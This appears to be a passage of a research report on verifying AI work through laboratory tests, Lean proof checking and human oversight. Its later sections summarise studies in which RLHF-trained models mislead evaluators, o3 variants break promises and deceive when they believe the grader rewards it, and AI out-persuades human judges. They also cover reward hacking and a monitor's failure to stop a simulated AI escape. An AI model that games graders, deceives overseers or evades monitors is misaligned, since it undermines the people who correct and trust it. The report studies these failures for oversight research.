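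In *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning*, Townley, Kladwang and colleagues (2026) used laboratory tests to compare RNA designs by experienced Eterna players with designs by AI methods. The 57 targets were pseudoknots, shapes in which the loop of one stem pairs with nucleotides outside that stem. The laboratory treated each RNA with a chemical that reacts mainly with unpaired nucleotides. A design's score was the percentage of nucleotides whose reactivity matched the target shape, and a score above 90 counted as success.

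| Round | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Most AI methods did worse than the players |
| 2 | The same 17 | Players and every AI method succeeded on at least 80% of the targets they tried |
| 3 | 20 new ones | Players solved 19, and the AI methods together solved 19 |
| 4 | 20 new, longer ones | Players solved 19, and the AI methods together solved 19 |

After the first round, the players and several AI methods began using RNet, a neural network that predicts the result of the chemical test and was trained on measurements of about a million earlier RNAs. Both groups improved, though in Round 2 they could also learn from their first attempts at the same targets. One of the leading AI methods, Struct2SeQ, was trained by reinforcement learning guided entirely by RNet. It did not need to copy players' moves, but it benefited indirectly from their work because RNet's data came from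 earlier Eterna experiments. In one round, according to *Struct2SeQ*, it generated 98,000 sequences per target, more than any player could design by hand.

Townley and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the Round 3 designs. They broke each intended pair of nucleotides with a mutation, then checked whether a second mutation that restored the pairing also restored the fold. AI designs passed for 90% of the targets and players' designs for 75%, but with only 20 targets, the gap could be chance. On this evidence, the AI methods match the best players and may be slightly better.

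### Do experts pick better protein designs?

Design programs produce many more proteins than a laboratory can test, so researchers must choose which to test, using either expert judgement or an automated score. The best test of expert judgement would apply both methods to the same pool of designs and measure both selections in the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a test for machine-designed proteins. *MoLRSI* (2026) compares 107 small molecules chosen by an AI agent with 241 chosen by experts, but the two sets come from separate studies whose laboratory methods may have differed.

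*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports how two of Anthropic's Claude models designed "binders", small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein, without expert selection. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word protocol. Claude decided where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and measured the designs, and 354 of the 1,320 with usable results bound to their targets.

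Six of the targets had also appeared in open contests, which gives a rough comparison with other designers.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
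| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The first four differences are too large to be luck, but the last two could easily be. Adaptyv, which ran the contests and one of the two laboratories, points out that Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times the contest's. Each of those two rates is based on a single binder.

The contests also included non-experts, and Claude's reading list had reports or results from four of the contests. Shanehsazzadeh therefore doesn't claim that Claude beat what experts could have done with the same tools and budget. But the evidence suggests that a laboratory can get many working designs without an expert approving each one.

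At an earlier TREM2 hackathon, AI agents and human teams worked on the same target. thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports that 12 of the agents' 35 designs bound (34%), against 25 of the human teams' 65 (38%). With so few designs, the difference doesn't show which group was better, and the human teams could also use AI tools. On a protein-design benchmark from Duke University's Romero Lab, a human expert scored 61.7 points and a fixed program 54.5, with agents based on GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 in between. Those models are now old, so the expert may no longer lead.

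Even when everybody uses AI tools, results vary widely. In *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues report a contest in which teams designed binders for engineered immune cells. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 worked, and the teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The teams' judgement may explain some of this range, but so may their choice of software and the computing power they had.

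Automated scores are also imperfect. Many measure a structure-prediction program's confidence that two proteins fit together. In a 2024 contest to bind EGFR, a protein involved in cancer, one such score ranked a random binder above a random non-binder about 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%), according to figures quoted in A-Alpha Bio's *Overconfident*. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which measured proteins chosen by three strategies, also concludes that structural confidence is a poor way to select proteins that work.

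One result from the same EGFR contest supports human selection. The organisers ranked 1,131 entries by automated score and sent the top 100 to the laboratory. Cradle's *Optimizing Cetuximab* reports that the company's ten designs ranked between 322nd and 623rd. They were tested only because the organisers also picked some entries for quality and novelty, and one of Cradle's designs won. But Cradle had started from cetuximab, an existing drug that binds EGFR, so its designs were more likely to succeed than their scores implied. Cradle's account also doesn't establish whether the organisers' other picks did better than the entries they passed over.

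A laboratory could test whether experts know something that the score doesn't capture as part of its normal work. With room for 100 tests, it might give 70 places to the highest-scoring designs, 15 to designs that experts like but whose scores are too low to qualify, and 15 to random picks from the other rejected designs. If the experts' picks bind more often than the random ones, the experts' judgement adds information to the score. A single round would reveal only a large difference, but the laboratory could combine results from later rounds to detect a smaller one.

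### What measurement leaves to people

Once the laboratory has measured a design, an expert's opinion on whether it works adds little, but a good forecast beforehand saves money by reducing the number of tests. In Claude's three main sets of campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, against 28% of all designs. Testing only top-ranked designs would therefore take about two tests per binder instead of three or four. But the ranking scores were almost no help in predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, although their scores were nearly as high as those for targets where many designs worked.

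Repeated measurement can correct such blind spots. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents designing short DNA strands to bind the blood-clotting protein thrombin. None of the 167 designs in the first round worked, because they stuck to the extra pieces of DNA attached for copying. Later rounds used the laboratory results, and the success rate rose to 26% and then 42%. The paper also tested 12 automated measures on designs for a second protein and found they could not have replaced the laboratory rounds.

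Laboratory measurements can also be wrong. The two laboratories that tested Claude's designs disagreed on 11% of the designs they both measured. For another target, neither laboratory got a usable result for any of the 120 designs, because the target protein clumped together.

People also have to decide what to measure. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* explains that a design in the immune-cell contest had to bind strongly enough to recognise its target but not so strongly that it exhausted the cell. A system rewarded only for stronger binding would eventually have made worse treatments. Anthropic's protocol called for some designs with sheet-like structure, which are harder to make. Only 13% of these bound, compared with 28% of the others, so a system rewarded only for its success rate would have stopped making them.

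Hazardous designs are different, because testing a toxin requires making it. Somebody has to forecast which designs would be dangerous and rule them out before the test. An AI system may come to make that forecast better than its users can, and testers can check part of its skill on harmless substitutes. But people still have to decide how much risk to accept and which targets nobody should work on.

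## Replacing step-by-step approval with a proof checker

A laboratory test shows whether a protein works, but not which of the designer's decisions were right. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so nobody has to approve the steps one by one. People still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

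### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a description of an object, and a proof as an object that fits the description. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". A function fits this description if it takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean works out what the function takes and returns, and accepts the proof if this matches the statement.

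People rarely build long proofs from such pieces by hand. They use *tactics*, small programs that each advance the proof by a step, for example by splitting a goal into two or simplifying an equation. A tactic can contain bugs, but it has to produce ordinary proof pieces, which a program called the *kernel* then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users have to trust the kernel but not the tactics, and that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and check the same proofs. The check is therefore the same whether a professor, a random search or a superhuman AI system suggested the step.

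A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than most human readers. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, discusses a textbook proof that needs *n*^*k* to be smaller than 2^*n*. Readers usually accept this because it is true for all large *n*. But when *k* = 3, it fails for every *n* from 2 to 9 (9³ is 729, while 2⁹ is 512), and Lean rejects the proof until someone handles those cases separately.

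The software around the kernel can still fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug of this kind. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave conflicting results about whether a certain piece of text was empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could make Lean show its check marks beside a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed the trick by showing an extra assumption about the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

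Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a trusted person write the statement in a separate file. The AI system supplies the proof, and several independently written kernels check that the proof establishes exactly that statement from permitted assumptions. The remaining risks include a human error in the statement.

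### How AlphaProof learned from checked proofs

DeepMind's AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues describe, treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of things still to prove, and each move is a tactic. The game ends when the program finds a complete proof or runs out of time.

AlphaProof started from human work. Its network first read a large amount of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a public library of Lean proofs written by people. This taught it to write Lean and to estimate roughly how many steps a proof still needed. The imitation stage took little compute, about 10 days on one of Google's AI chips.

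The next problem was finding enough theorems to practise on. A Go program can start every game from an empty board, but no single starting position leads to all of mathematics, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. The team therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Experts translated the first 2,500 or so problems by hand. To improve the translator, the team kept the translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's. Translation took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 then used to train AlphaProof to solve the problems.

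The translator made many mistakes. Experts who judged its versions of 50 Olympiad problems accepted 60% overall and only a third of the combinatorics problems. These mistakes did little harm in training, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The training system picked one of those two goals at random for each attempt.

During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a step split the problem into two parts that needed five and three more tactics, only the longer part counted, and the score from there was −5 instead of −8. This encouraged the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Nobody rated steps as natural or promising. The network learned to predict how many steps remained, and a search used those predictions to decide which lines of proof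 to pursue. The program trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, though a tenth of each training batch came from Mathlib.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated hundreds of thousands of variations of each one and trained on them before trying again. The table shows how much the extra computing helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (excluding geometry) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

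| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, training on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, training on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together the two programs scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. This time experts wrote the five statements in Lean by hand instead of relying on the translator, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned nothing.

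### Rating the steps or only the answer

Most language models reason in ordinary language, which no proof checker can verify. Developers can have people rate each step, or they can ignore the steps and compare the final answer with a known one.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school-level problems, either by rating each step or by scoring only the final answer. The two methods led to about the same number of right answers, and scoring only the answers took much less human work. But models trained only on answers more often reached the right one through faulty reasoning. With step ratings, or a learned imitation of them, 3.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

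*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human ratings of steps. One network learned to score solutions from those ratings, and another learned from final answers. Each network then selected the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts at every problem. The selected solution was correct 78.2% of the time with the network trained on steps and 72.4% with the one trained on answers. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two networks had learned from different sets of solutions, but a smaller and better controlled experiment also favoured step ratings.

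The raters could mark a step as neutral if it was valid but a poor idea. A rater weaker than the model will probably lose the ability to tell whether a step is a good idea before losing the ability to tell whether it is valid. A careful rater can check a line of algebra, but knowing whether it will help solve the problem takes the kind of foresight that the professionals lacked at move 37.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason without step ratings or the usual stage of imitating worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek's researchers argued that such solutions could limit the model to human ways of reasoning and keep it from finding better ones. Their argument resembles the case for AlphaGo Zero, although R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

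R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program checked the final results. Suppose it writes 16 answers and 4 are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes each right answer more likely with a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of about 0.6. The weight applies to the whole answer, so a bad step in a right answer is reinforced as much as a good one. Over many questions, though, bad steps should turn up more often in wrong answers. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from that question.

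During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its work, though nobody had directly rewarded either behavior.

DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps and given it up. Its researchers found it hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. People could not rate enough steps, and models did not rate them reliably. The researchers also expected a learned step-scorer to lead to reward hacking, because the model in training would find steps that the scorer overrated. This is consistent with the work of Lightman and colleagues, who used their scorer to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek agreed that step-scorers were useful for that purpose, and a model has far more opportunity to exploit a scorer's mistakes when it trains against the scorer.

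R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples to the training and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. In this report's terms, that reward was closer to a value constraint than a competence signal.

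Developers have since found other ways to judge the reasoning. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) trains a scorer on final answers alone and derives a score for each word by comparing the scorer's probabilities with those of a reference model. Updating the scorer throughout training makes its mistakes harder to exploit. DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to compare. It used experts' grades to train one model to find faults in written proofs and another to check whether those faults were real. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

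In formal mathematics, the checker can also score individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes this approach. The checker can establish that a step is valid, but a valid step can still be useless. A program could rewrite *a* + *b* as *b* + *a*, change it back, and repeat this forever without an error. Rewarding each valid step would encourage this loop, just as the teacher's approval encouraged Pac-Man to move back and forth. AlphaProof avoids this by penalizing every step.

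### Machine-checked results in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts written by an internal model. They contain solutions to 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), though the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Some results came without a Lean proof, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these could have issues.

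Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem with *n* variables that can each be true or false. A solver has to decide whether some choice of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

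2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. It shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and still 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist who wrote the post, had not checked the proof, but two days after the announcement he wrote that it was safe to consider the hypothesis false. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and that result also has a Lean proof.

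In November, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the largest number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, with six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three, exactly meets this limit. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* how Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter 5% above Hirsch's limit. That left open whether a larger limit, polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, always holds. OpenAI's paper shows that no such limit exists, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proof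 checker Lean has checked its proofs.

Huiberts writes that researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. If they had rated the AI's early steps towards a counterexample, those who believed the conjecture might well have given those steps low ratings. The kernel could check the finished argument regardless of what anyone believed about the conjecture.

### When the formal statement is wrong

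A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that however high one counts, there are still larger primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A correct translation is:

- For every number *N*, there is a number *p* such that *p* > *N*, **and** *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

A careless translator might write this instead:

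- For every number *N*, there is a number *p* such that **if** *p* > *N*, **then** *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

The second version looks similar, but choosing *p* = 0 proves it in one line. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 0 is never greater than *N*, and an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but the proof has nothing to do with twin primes.

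A proof that comes too easily is a warning sign, so AlphaProof's translation process included quick attempts to prove or disprove each candidate statement. It also translated statements back and compared them with the original. Another test is to change the part that ought to matter. If "prime" becomes "both larger and smaller than 5", no number qualifies, yet the same proof still works for the careless version, which shows that the statement never depended on primes.

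An independent expert should read the formal statement of any important result. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. This took far less trust than accepting the whole paper, because a person only had to get the statement and its definitions right.

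The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true, but a user who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have thought that their own argument had passed.

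Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch matters mainly to people who want to reuse the paper's stronger estimate, because they can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

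They also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is, in general, a problem no computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translation goes wrong in practice. When a sentence is ambiguous, its author can often explain what they meant.

### Choosing the question and understanding the answer

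The Navier–Stokes proof also shows that a correct translation of the official question may not be enough. There was a million-dollar prize for settling whether the equations can "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. The official statement from 2000 allowed solutions with an external force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI's AI used a force designed to cause the blow-up. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had been thinking of fluids without such a force. Three mathematicians soon proved that the method can't work without the force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved."

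Diego Córdoba, who had spent years on that version, disagrees that the force is unnatural, pointing out that every real fluid is under some external force. A proof checker can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which theorem is interesting. The episode resembles reward hacking, except that the fault lay in a statement that people had written 26 years earlier and few had thought to question.

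People also have to work out what a theorem is good for. Szeider calculated from the choices made in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. It therefore won't make 3-SAT software faster, as readers of the headlines might have expected it to. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because rewriting those problems as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Lean's check confirms that the proof is correct but doesn't show these limits.

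Checking every step doesn't guarantee that a person understands the proof either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad for many hours as a graduate student in 1985, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow began to present it, the supervisor asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow had none. Fortnow understood the result only years later, after writing a different proof of it with a colleague. The public record of Anthropic's 3-SAT paper describes a similar situation with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

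Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation, giving up the best running time to make the argument clearer. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Fortnow also finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does, and suggests that readers who get stuck ask an AI system for help.

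STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, to check whether authors understand what they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, so the video is weaker evidence than live questions would be.

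## When only people can judge the result

Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably check whether a research plan is promising or a summary of a long report is fair. A person has to read the work and judge it. If developers train the system on those judgments, they reward whatever looks good to the reader, which works only as long as the reader can tell whether the work is actually good.

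### How approval can rise while quality stays the same

Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, half of them good, and a person approves the ones that look good.

| | Looks good | Looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 20 |
| Bad | 5 | 45 |

Of the 35 actions the person approves, 30 (86%) are good, compared with 50% for actions chosen at random. But the person rejects 20 of the 50 good actions (40%), and AlphaGo's move 37 would have been one of them.

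Now suppose developers train the system to earn more approval. It can propose better actions or make bad ones look better, and the reward is the same either way. If training makes 15 more of the bad actions look good, the person approves 50 actions, of which only 30 (60%) are good. The proposals are no better than before, but the approval rate has risen from 35% to 50%, so an operator who tracked only that rate would think the training had worked.

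The problem would show up in the person's error rates. Their *false-positive rate*, the share of bad actions they approve, has risen from 10% to 40%, and their overall error rate from 25% to 40%. To calculate either rate, the operator needs some cases where somebody has used a slower method to find out which actions were good.

A rise to 50 approvals could also come from better judgment. Suppose the person had help that let them correctly judge half of the 20 bad actions that now look good and half of the 20 good actions that now look bad. They would again approve 50 actions, but 40 of them (80%) would be good.

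### Evaluators misled by trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured these error rates with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

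In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The correct answers to the questions came from people who had worked without a time limit, and the programs were checked with a much larger set of tests.

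| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

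Before training, the reading model made mistakes that were easy to notice, such as arguing for one answer and then choosing the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model learned to pass the kind of test that people write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find, so a person choosing between the two would probably have picked the trained model's program, even though it was worse.

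The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, only ten people judged the programs, and the evaluators would probably have done better with more time. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The team also tried to detect wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model in this study.

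### Learning what the grader rewards

A more capable model can also work out who or what is grading it and adjust its behavior to suit that grader. This is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained one copy of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use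 a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript the researchers picked out, the model recalled that the leadership opposed broken promises, reasoned that a grader would only run the tests, and called its own plan "explicit deception". A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result.

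The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some sets. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed much less over training. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

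An automatic program did the grading in these documents, and OpenAI's released models have had safety training that these versions lacked. But when developers turn human ratings into a reward, people do the grading. A model could then learn to behave well when it expects to be rated, and the actions people approved would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Persuading the judge

People often decide whether to approve a proposal after reading the system's own case for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans persuade. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

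| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

During their coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment with real donations to Save the Children, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

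The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims was nearly unrelated to whether they thought the partner had lied.

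The experiment measured opinions about policy, which have no agreed right answers, so it doesn't show how often persuasion leads a judge into error. The AI's effect also faded from about 13 points to 2 over the following months, but an approved action goes ahead at once, before the effect can fade. An operator could limit the length of a system's explanations and have judges record a first opinion before they read one. But a length limit would only make the system about as persuasive as a very good human debater, and a short explanation might leave out facts the judge needs.

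### Giving the judge help

*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. The simplest method lets the judge talk to an AI assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone, which is also better than the average human-AI combination in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. But the model was there to help, and nobody had trained it to win the person's approval.

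A more structured form of help is a *critique*, in which a model lists the faults in a piece of work and the person checks each one. This should help if confirming a fault is easier than finding it. For example, a reader might never notice that a proof divides by zero on page 40, but can check it in a minute once somebody points it out.

In the worked example, training left the person with 50 approved actions, 20 of them bad. Suppose a critic exposes 15 of the 20, but also persuades the person to reject 6 of the 30 good ones because of faults that aren't real. That leaves 24 good actions and 5 bad ones, so 83% of the approved actions are good, up from 60%. The critic doesn't recover the 20 good actions that the person had already rejected, because it only looks for reasons to reject, and recovering them requires somebody to argue for them.

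*Debate* adds that other side by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each tries to expose errors in the other's case, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Ideally, a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. But a debater might build a long argument with a flaw that its opponent can't find, which researchers call an *obfuscated argument*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when some forms of debate still work against such arguments. Debate also depends on the two systems actually opposing each other, and they might cooperate to mislead the judge.

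The most relevant test of critiques, debate and similar help for human judges would use mistakes that a model has learned to make convincing. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of such help had not used mistakes of this kind. Help that catches ordinary mistakes could still miss those that remain after a model is trained to win human approval.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

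In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In one, the overseer judged a debate. In another, it checked a program for a fault the opponent might have hidden. The third was Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In the fourth, a simulated crisis, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

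Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. They used the lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points stronger than the overseer in general ability.

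| Game | Successful oversight | What random play would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost nothing |
| Hidden fault in code | 10.0% | Almost nothing |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Almost nothing |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, though the one for debate can't fall much below 50%.

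These figures already account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table assumes that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the oversight game against an opponent of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. It shows the chance of overseeing a system whose general ability is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

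| Stages | Overseer's advantage at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% |
| 3 | 267 points | 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 56% |

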